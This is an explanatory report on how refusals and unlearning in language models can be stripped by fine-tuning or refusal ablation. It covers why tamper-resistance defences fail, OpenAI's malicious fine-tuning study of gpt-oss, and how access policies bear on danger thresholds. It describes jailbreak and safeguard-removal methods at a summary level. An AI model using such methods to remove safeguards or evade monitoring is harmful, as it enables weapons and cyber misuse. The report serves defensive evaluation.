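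Guessing also distorts the scores. Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so a model that picked at random would get about 25 per cent right. If it complied with 95 per cent of requests, it would score 0.24, six times the score of the model in the example that is accurate but usually refuses. Correcting for guesses would barely affect the 18-fold increase, but it would change comparisons between model sizes. An accuracy of 55 per cent is equivalent to answering 40 per cent of the questions from knowledge and guessing the rest, while 85 per cent is equivalent to answering 80 per cent from knowledge. On that reading, the largest Llama model can answer about twice as many questions from knowledge as the smallest, and the safety gap grows faster with size than the published scores show.

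Neither number measures harm, since picking the right answer from four is much easier than guiding someone through weeks of laboratory work. As Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, a model may also be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, in which case the product of the two numbers overstates the danger. The measure works better for comparing two versions of the same model than for deciding whether either crosses a danger threshold.

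### Whether removal damages the model

A thief gains less if removing the refusals also makes the model less capable. Early results suggested it didn't. The 70-billion-parameter model that Lermen and colleagues altered scored 63 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 62 per cent for the original.

Multiple-choice tests can miss some of the damage, though. Dombrowski and colleagues also had their models write free-form answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. After fine-tuning, the answers were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation caused almost no loss. A thief with a large model therefore has a cheap way to remove refusals that appears to leave the quality of its answers nearly intact.

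Careless tampering can damage the model much more. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B without trying to preserve its other abilities, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 per cent. The altered model would answer almost anything, but its answers were probably not very useful. This is why the team set its limit on lost ability, and a developer testing its own model needs a similar limit to avoid mistaking a broken model for a dangerous one.

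Refusal ablation may also harm a model's capabilities more than it first appeared to. People who use it often check how much it shifts the model's first word on harmless requests, but *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that a small shift does not guarantee a small loss of capability.

Other changes might not appear in a test of ability. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examines a model's inclinations by having it play the research director of an investment fund, predicting each week whether a share price will rise or fall. All versions of the model receive the same briefings, and the outcome is close to a coin toss, so a consistent difference between versions reflects optimism or caution rather than skill. The paper reports such side effects in several model families.

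Most of these experiments scored single answers, but small losses in performance could matter more in long tasks. If a task has twenty steps and a model's success rate at each step falls from 98 to 95 per cent, its chance of completing all twenty without an error falls from 67 to 36 per cent. A thief might accept that in exchange for a model that never refuses, or might spend more on a method that does less damage. To find out what a thief would have, evaluators should test the altered model on whole tasks.

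### Training refusals to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards that still work when an attacker has the model. The best-known method is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). It repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that the attack would achieve less. The researchers applied it both to refusals and to safeguards that suppress weapons-related knowledge.

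Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method against up to 26 attacks and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas a handful of steps removes ordinary refusals. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples. The researchers assumed an attacker with a limited budget, reasoning that anyone able to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could build a model without safeguards.

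Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) soon cast doubt on these claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which re-examined TAR and a similar method called RepNoise. TAR's developers by then claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

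Qi, Wei and colleagues used the original code and settings but ran each attack five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time, and defeated both RepNoise and TAR. In some settings, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR had lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, but the most successful runs raised it above 60 per cent, close to its original level. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks on TAR more reliable.

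These TAR results concern suppressed knowledge rather than refusals. Qi, Wei and colleagues did not test the refusal version because its developers had reported only marginal benefits. The tests also revealed side effects that matter for refusals. One version of the protected model complied with 58 per cent of a set of generally harmful requests, up from 22 per cent before protection, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74 to under 2 per cent. A later version often answered innocent biology questions with nonsense.

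Results from 2026 are little better. Hossain and colleagues tested five protected versions of a Llama 3 model. TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12, but the model it protected scored only 18 per cent on the general knowledge test before any attack, against 45 per cent for the unprotected model. They then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

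A defence called Booster helped when the team limited the attack to a few steps and very little harmful data. After that weak attack, one Qwen3 model scored 0.07 with the defence and 0.56 without it. Such protection might reduce accidents or slow a customer whose training data the developer controls, but a thief doesn't face those limits on steps or data.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of the field by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), estimates that the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outsiders test them, although developers often claim thousands. Even thousands of steps, it adds, may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The title of a May 2026 paper states a similar conclusion: *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Counting steps may also be the wrong test,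 since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that someone running a model can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity without training it, at much lower cost.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the work sufficiently burdensome. A developer could still give such a defence some credit when setting a danger threshold, if the developer stated what the defence withstands. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 safe should resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover an hour-long attack or better tools.

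For refusals, the equivalent would be a budget, a length of time and a set of methods, which a tester could compare with those of the reference actor. Raising the cost of removal from $500 to $500,000 would put it beyond the means of many criminal groups, but not of a state. Only one group would have to pay, since it could pass the altered copy to everyone else. The cost may also fall before long. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* observes that an attacker may have another AI model to help with the engineering.

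## Whether fine-tuning restores or raises dangerous capability

The third premise of the argument for assuming theft is that a thief who has stripped out a model's refusals can train it further to restore or raise its dangerous capability. Fine-tuning could unlock an ability that refusals had blocked, restore one that the developer tried to delete, or add one that the model never had.

Experiments on refusal removal showed that unlocking a hidden ability is cheap, and it has stayed fairly cheap for much stronger models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026 that can build working cyberattacks.

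Restoring a capability and adding one are hard to tell apart, because either way the model does better on dangerous questions after training. One test is to train the model on something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of virology questions correctly, and 65 per cent after training on encyclopedia articles about other subjects. The articles can't have taught it virology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already. If the score rises only after training on thousands of virology papers, the papers probably supplied the knowledge.

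### Restoring knowledge the developer tried to delete

Developers can try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process researchers call unlearning. A typical method trains the model on passages about the dangerous subject to disrupt how it processes them, and on ordinary passages to preserve its other abilities. If the deletion worked, a thief who removed the model's refusals would still get little information about pathogens from it.

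Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one published by another team, for 65 models in total. They tried to recover the unlearned knowledge with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering with the weights or internal activity. They scored the models on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test from the safety gap study, on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

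The table shows results for the original model and four of the methods. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives the quality of the model's conversation before any attack.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
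| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Before any attack, all four methods seem to have reduced the model to guessing. But with at most 16 steps and 128 examples, the fine-tuning attacks recovered more than 30 percentage points against every method that had left the model useful. Against six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points. TAR resisted the attacks best, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

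The training examples were biology papers, so they may have taught the model a little. But 128 passages could hardly cover a test of more than 1,000 questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Like refusal training, unlearning seems to be shallow. Jain and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, which a little more training can remove.

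These results come from one small model and a test with known flaws. Another team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the same questions. TAR's score of 36 per cent after the attack is therefore weak evidence that the model knows anything about the subject. The other methods' scores of 57 to 71 per cent are harder to attribute to such shortcuts.

### Using fine-tuning to anticipate jailbreaks

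Che and colleagues also found a reason to fine-tune a model in testing even if nobody is likely to steal it. A developer can't try every possible prompt, so customers might find stronger jailbreaks than the developer did. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 models.

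A fine-tuned version can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. This use of fine-tuning also weakens the argument that closed models need only be tested with prompts because customers can't change the weights.

But the estimate may be too cautious. For the model protected by representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the score by 2 points and the best tampering attack raised it by 40. The higher figure is appropriate for a thief, but if jailbreaks never improve much, a developer who used it for ordinary customers would greatly overstate what those customers could do.

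### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer could instead keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data.

Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on the subject. The strict version discarded every flagged document, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the documents flagged in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge.

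The team then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after their initial training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text also did not improve their answers on hazardous biology. The same Wikipedia training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method closely related to representation rerouting, because circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge that filtering had largely kept out.

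The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed rate of $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more for little extra money.

They expect the training data to be the greater obstacle. They attacked their models with 24,453 documents collected by WMDP's creators, who reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions. Truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble and require more expertise. A novice who stole a filtered model would therefore need help from the kind of expert the model was supposed to replace. A state may have such experts, but it would also need the model less.

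The experiment was limited to small models that were weaker than other open-weight models of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. The tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice and similar questions, not laboratory work. Larger models can learn more from each document, and Casper and colleagues note that it is unclear whether those models would need more extensive filtering.

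Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A thief could easily do both by fine-tuning a stolen model and connecting it to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model would add little danger, since the thief could use the search engine without it. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because they wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A good score therefore shows only that the model can find an answer in a short passage. A stronger model might compare hundreds of papers and work out which details matter for a particular experiment, which a novice could not do. Its general scientific ability would then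 be dangerous even if the model had no stored knowledge of pathogens.

The team also tried teaching models false information about hazardous biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test.

### Partial filtering in commercial models

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, with much less effect. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To check the effect of the halving, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. After OpenAI trained away both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology.

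The result may differ from O'Brien's because of how much material was left. If 200 documents explain a technique, removing half leaves 100, which may be enough for a large model. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter, but developers often publish too few of them for a close comparison. Casper and colleagues also doubt that filtering can work as well in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders rely on much of the same knowledge.

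In October 2026, before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the later stages of the model's training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, these stages were reinforcement learning and an intermediate stage just after the main training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. On Moonshot's own test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, the score fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

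This was a smaller intervention than O'Brien's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably still has whatever K3 learned about hacking during its main training. K3's weights were also already public. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it released the new weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

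To learn how much protection the removal gives, someone would have to fine-tune the released model on exploit-writing and measure how quickly it gets back to 90.5 per cent. Even if restoring that score were difficult, a thief would still have a model that succeeds four times out of five on this test.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The most detailed public attempt to add dangerous capability to a model is OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before the release, the researchers trained the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

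OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is comparable to what Anthropic's old 1 per cent rule would have allowed for a large model. It is the imagined attacker's budget, not the amount OpenAI spent on the study. The researchers also used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few criminals would have, so in that respect the test simulated a stronger attacker than the one described.

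The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which removed nearly all its refusals but preserved its general abilities. They then trained it to do biology tasks using a web browser. The training data included public and internal biology datasets, the data OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find.

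The altered model improved substantially on many biology tests. The largest gains came on long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. This gain mainly reflects the removal of refusals. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made training data for that skill.

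The team compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that rarely refused. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below its High threshold for biology. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on an internal test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, but did worse than o3 on the other three internal tests. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

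The maliciously trained gpt-oss also scored 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model of the time, when both could browse the web. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological risk without greatly advancing what people could already do. The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training.

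The extra training improved cybersecurity performance very little. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden piece of text. Afterwards, the model did slightly better on unseen professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks that an attacker must explore and break into step by step. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without hints.

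Wallace and colleagues offer several explanations. Most of the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tasks of this kind, so a little more practice on hacking challenges did not fix these problems.

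The team also tried training the model to imitate successful attempts by a stronger one, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps, but these techniques raised the score by no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts were more promising. The team estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges if it had about 367 attempts at each. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to break into a live network unnoticed probably could not.

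The study therefore gives only limited support to the idea that fine-tuning makes a model much more dangerous. Much of what looked like new ability in biology came from removing refusals that had hidden existing ability and from giving the model a better browser. A tester who made only those two changes would have found much of the danger.

The team acknowledges that a determined attacker might do better. Its datasets were small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The team used simple tools and did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of its tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps of an attack.

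### METR's review

METR reviewed the study's methods before OpenAI released the model, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

METR made 17 recommendations, classing six as highly urgent, and some of them improved the experiment. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test overstated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran it again. OpenAI also added the training data with deliberate mistakes after METR suggested data closer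 to this test, and it reported separate results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing requests.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, explain them or describe how it had registered them. Readers therefore know that altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how much better it would have had to perform for OpenAI to change its rating.

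The review also left out an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result, which others then adapt. Someone who stole the weights could benefit in the same way if the stolen copy spread.

### What larger training budgets can add

Open-weight models have improved so much since August 2025 that the gpt-oss results are a poor guide to how a current model would respond to fine-tuning. The main weaknesses of gpt-oss included handling tools poorly and giving up too soon. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. By the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 could keep track of an attack, interpret its tools' output and recover from failed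 approaches.

TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 also completed a simulated network attack in the AISI and CAISI tests. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. By September, GLM-5.3 had built complete exploits for V8 in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 achieved by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

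Fine-tuning on hacking may add more to such models than it did to gpt-oss. Knowing more about software flaws does little for a model that keeps giving up, but a model that can carry out a long task may be able to use the knowledge. A thief can add less, though, if the developer has already trained the model heavily on hacking.

Moonshot's figures suggest roughly how much each kind of training contributes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor scored 33 per cent on the exploit-writing test. The new model scored 81 per cent without the cybersecurity material and 90.5 per cent with it, so 48 of the 57.5 points gained came without that material and only 9.5 depended on it. The split is approximate, because ordinary programming practice also teaches skills that hackers use, and a score near the top of a test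 has little room to rise. It is still consistent with OpenAI's finding that, for hacking, gpt-oss mainly lacked general competence at long tasks.

The same figures show that a finished model can still improve a great deal. Moonshot gave the model it had released in July much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and three months later had one that was far better at writing exploits. A thief would need a comparable training operation to do the same. A criminal gang almost certainly wouldn't have one, though a state might.

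Evaluators can use these results to decide how far to fine-tune for each reference actor. For a thief with a few thousand dollars, evaluators should remove the model's refusals, supply good tools, and undo any unlearning with a short round of fine-tuning. They can count thorough filtering of the main training data as some protection, provided they also test the model with access to relevant papers. For a thief with millions of dollars, evaluators need something like the 2025 gpt-oss experiment, which made the model modestly more capable than a version with a browser and its refusals removed. For a state with its own AI laboratory, even that experiment may not be enough, and evaluators would have to estimate how much the model could improve over several months of large-scale training.

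### Fine-tuning for AI research

The gpt-oss study did not measure how much fine-tuning would improve the model's ability to do AI research, even though self-improvement is one of the three risks that OpenAI's framework tracks. Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was far from the High level and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that. Their expectation was reasonable for a model that struggled to manage its time in a hacking contest, but it is less reliable for models that can work on their own for much longer.

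Fine-tuning would probably help a thief less with machine-learning research than with biology. Developers seldom train models to refuse ordinary machine-learning work, so removing refusals should add little capability. Developers also want models that are good at this research and already try hard to improve them, which should leave less for a thief to add. And if research, like hacking, depends mostly on general competence at long tasks, making a model better at it would take broad and expensive training.

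Moonshot's extra training is weak evidence of the size of the gain. On the company's internal test of long programming projects, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent, against 55.95 for Kimi K3, a much smaller rise than in exploit-writing. But programming is only part of AI research, which also involves choosing experiments and interpreting their results. A direct test would be to fine-tune a current model on research tasks with a stated budget, then compare it with the original on projects neither was trained on.

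## Fine-tuning through the developer's own service

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a developer's or cloud company's service can badly weaken its refusals, as a 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo did with only ten training examples. But the altered model stays on the company's servers, where the company can still monitor it and shut it off. Danger thresholds should therefore treat this customer separately from someone who jailbreaks the model and someone who steals it.

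### What the developer still controls

The customer uploads the training examples, so the developer can inspect them before training starts. Microsoft screens the data automatically, and the job fails if harmful content exceeds a set level of severity. Developers can also test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes tests in 13 categories of harm. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model.

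Such tests should catch some crude attempts to strip out refusals, but they are a poor check on dangerous capability. Their categories include hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts, but none is devoted to biological weapons or cyberattacks. The tests also measure what a model will say, so a model could pass if fine-tuning made it much better at virology but left its refusals intact.

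Once the fine-tuned model is in use, the developer can still screen questions and answers, keep records, and close the account. A developer that sells fine-tuning has to rely heavily on these measures, because a little training can undo refusals and unlearning.

Checks on the training data help, but *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that hostile jobs can pass basic moderation, and that a more thorough AI auditor caught 56.2 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless jobs. If 20 of a service's 10,000 jobs were hostile, an auditor with those error rates would flag about 111 jobs, 11 of them hostile, and miss the other 9 hostile jobs. Human reviewers could manage 111 jobs, so the auditor would be worth having. But a developer couldn't base a safety claim on it if a single successful attack might lead to a catastrophe.

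### What only a thief can do

A thief can train the model on any data without anyone checking it, and can edit the weights directly, as refusal ablation requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts the access that developers could give outside evaluators into levels. The middle level, "grey-box" access, includes fine-tuning on unfiltered data. "White-box" access adds full use of the model's internal activity and the ability to change the loss function, the formula that defines what training should improve. A thief has all of this access, while an ordinary fine-tuning customer can't even train on unfiltered data.

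Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could provide deep access through an interface that keeps the weights on their own servers. Evaluators could then measure much of what a thief might achieve, without needing their own copy of the model. Someone with white-box access might still be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights.

A thief also has more time than a customer. Suppose an attacker needs six months of help with a weapon, and the developer has a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing and closing the account. A customer would have a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of getting all six months from one account, while a thief could be sure of getting them. The same monitoring would achieve very little against someone who needs one afternoon's help with a piece of malware.

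*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) plays down the difference between customers and people who hold the weights. It argues that restricting open weights leaves the main weakness in place, because attackers can also fine-tune away the safeguards of closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) agrees that this is possible but argues that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The difference in price is doubtful, since the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The argument from irreversibility is much stronger, because a developer can switch off a customer's altered model on the day it discovers the problem, but nobody can recall a downloaded or stolen copy.

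Closing a fine-tuning service doesn't remove the whole risk, because ordinary customers can still obtain the model's outputs and train another model on them. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that the outputs of a well-safeguarded model can help train an open-weight model that has no safeguards.

### Anthropic's warning and vetted access

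The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test an ASL-3 model in every form it offered, including any fine-tuning service. The model would pass only if expert attackers found no catastrophic misuse of practical importance. Anthropic warned that passing might be "difficult or impossible" if it released the weights or provided unmoderated fine-tuning.

Anthropic kept the warning in the 2025 version but changed the "possible ease" of removing safeguards through fine-tuning to "likely ease". It also limited the warning about fine-tuning to "untrusted users".

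The warning is a prediction, and it allows for moderated fine-tuning and fine-tuning by people Anthropic trusts. It is about whether to release a model, not about the danger threshold. For models below ASL-3, the 2023 policy required only that Anthropic filter the training data and run automated checks that the fine-tuned models were still harmless.

There is a case for treating unmoderated fine-tuning like released weights, even though filters would still screen the customer's questions and the model's answers. A developer that didn't check the fine-tuning data would have little idea what the altered model had learned, and would be relying on filters designed for a different model.

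Both versions also allowed access for vetted users. In 2023, Anthropic said it might, for example, offer a small group of vetted researchers biology capabilities that are useful for cancer research but also potentially harmful. The 2025 version let Anthropic share a model with reduced safeguards if other controls gave equivalent assurance. These could include vetting users, securing and monitoring their access, keeping logs, and planning how to respond to incidents.

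Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program applies a similar idea to computer security. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, verified organisations can use four Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, for defensive work without the usual restrictions on requests that could also help attackers. This gives them a more compliant model without fine-tuning.

Vetting changes the reference actor, because the likely attacker becomes a dishonest employee of an approved organisation or someone who has stolen the organisation's login. A login is usually easier to steal than a model's weights, but the developer can cancel a stolen login.

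### What each policy implies for testing

Theft aside, a developer's access policy affects how evaluators should prepare a model for testing and which safeguards the developer can take into account when deciding whether to release it. Each row of the table adds to the preparation in the row above.

| Access policy | Preparation before judging the danger threshold | Protections that can count towards release |
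|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Remove refusals; add good prompts and tools | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account closure |
| Moderated fine-tuning | Train on dangerous material that might get past the data checks | Data checks, filters, monitoring, account closure |
| Fine-tuning for vetted users | Train on unfiltered data, within the users' likely budgets | Vetting, secure access, logs, account closure |
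| Released weights | Train and edit the model as a well-funded attacker would | Only gaps in the model's knowledge that are costly to fill |

A model can therefore cross a danger threshold when its developer changes the access policy, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the threshold is 60 on a virology test, and a model scores 55 with its refusals removed and 62 after further training through the developer's service. The model stays below the threshold until the developer starts selling fine-tuning.

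### Which models customers can fine-tune at the end of 2026

Customers can fine-tune only a few of the leading closed models, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Its remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027.

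Customers can fine-tune only old models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o for work with images, and o4-mini, but no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and customers' fine-tuned versions of it on 14 January 2027. This timetable covers the self-serve platform, so OpenAI could still make private arrangements with particular clients.

Anthropic's models are even less accessible for fine-tuning. In July 2026, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. But under the rules in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers could no longer start fine-tuning it after 10 March 2026, and AWS retired it on 10 September in the only region that had offered fine-tuning for it. Public listings therefore suggest that customers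 can't currently fine-tune any Claude model.

Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from the generation before Gemini 4. Google Cloud made this fine-tuning generally available on 20 November 2026. Customers can also continue training a version they have already fine-tuned.

Google appears to have restricted fine-tuning of some earlier models to approved customers. In *Allowlist request*, a forum post from 2026, a customer building a live interview tool asks for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The post is weak evidence that Google vetted customers for safety, since companies also limit previews when they lack capacity.

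A distributor's terms can differ from the developer's. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee's post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), said that Microsoft would keep letting existing customers fine-tune those two OpenAI models. An evaluator who looked only at OpenAI's timetable would miss this continued access. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this problem by requiring the company to document how its models would meet the same safety criteria on a partner's systems.

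Open-weight models are much easier to fine-tune, and people who lack the hardware can rent it. AWS added gpt-oss-120b and eleven other models to a service that runs the training for the customer (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). A cloud company could refuse a suspicious job, but the customer could download the weights and train them elsewhere.

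*The Open-Weight Paradox* states that most commercial offerings include fine-tuning access, but this no longer describes the strongest closed models well. Someone who wanted to train a model for hacking in December 2026 would probably do better to download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 than to use a closed developer's fine-tuning service.

### Whether the threshold should follow the policy

Developers choose their access policy, so there is a good case for letting the threshold depend on it. If a developer doesn't sell fine-tuning, testing the model as if customers could fine-tune it would overstate the risk from lawful access. Charnock and colleagues similarly consider fine-tuning tests especially valuable for models that users can modify. OpenAI and Meta already take roughly this approach.

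A developer can start offering fine-tuning after evaluators have assessed the model. Claude 3 Haiku came out in March 2024 without a fine-tuning service. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) announced one in July, and AWS made it generally available in November. Haiku was a small model and nobody considered it capable of catastrophic harm, but a developer could open a more dangerous model to fine-tuning just as quickly.

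Some developers may plan such a change from the start. Casper and colleagues describe fine-tuning services as a possible step towards releasing a model's weights. A developer using a service this way would typically not restrict the training data, in order to learn how people might misuse the model after its release. Judging that model only by its first access policy would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

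Regular retesting can miss these changes. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The Haiku preview began about four months after the model's release, so a six-month schedule alone would have missed it. OpenAI's commitment to reassess a model when it starts to offer fine-tuning is better suited, provided the reassessment finishes before customers get access and covers distributors.

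A developer therefore has reason to test early in case its policy changes, but it doesn't have to treat every closed model as if customers could already fine-tune it. In the virology example, the developer could record both scores before release and use 55 as long as it didn't offer fine-tuning, knowing that offering it would put the model over the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 headroom for its own fine-tuning products served a similar purpose without requiring a separate result for each policy.

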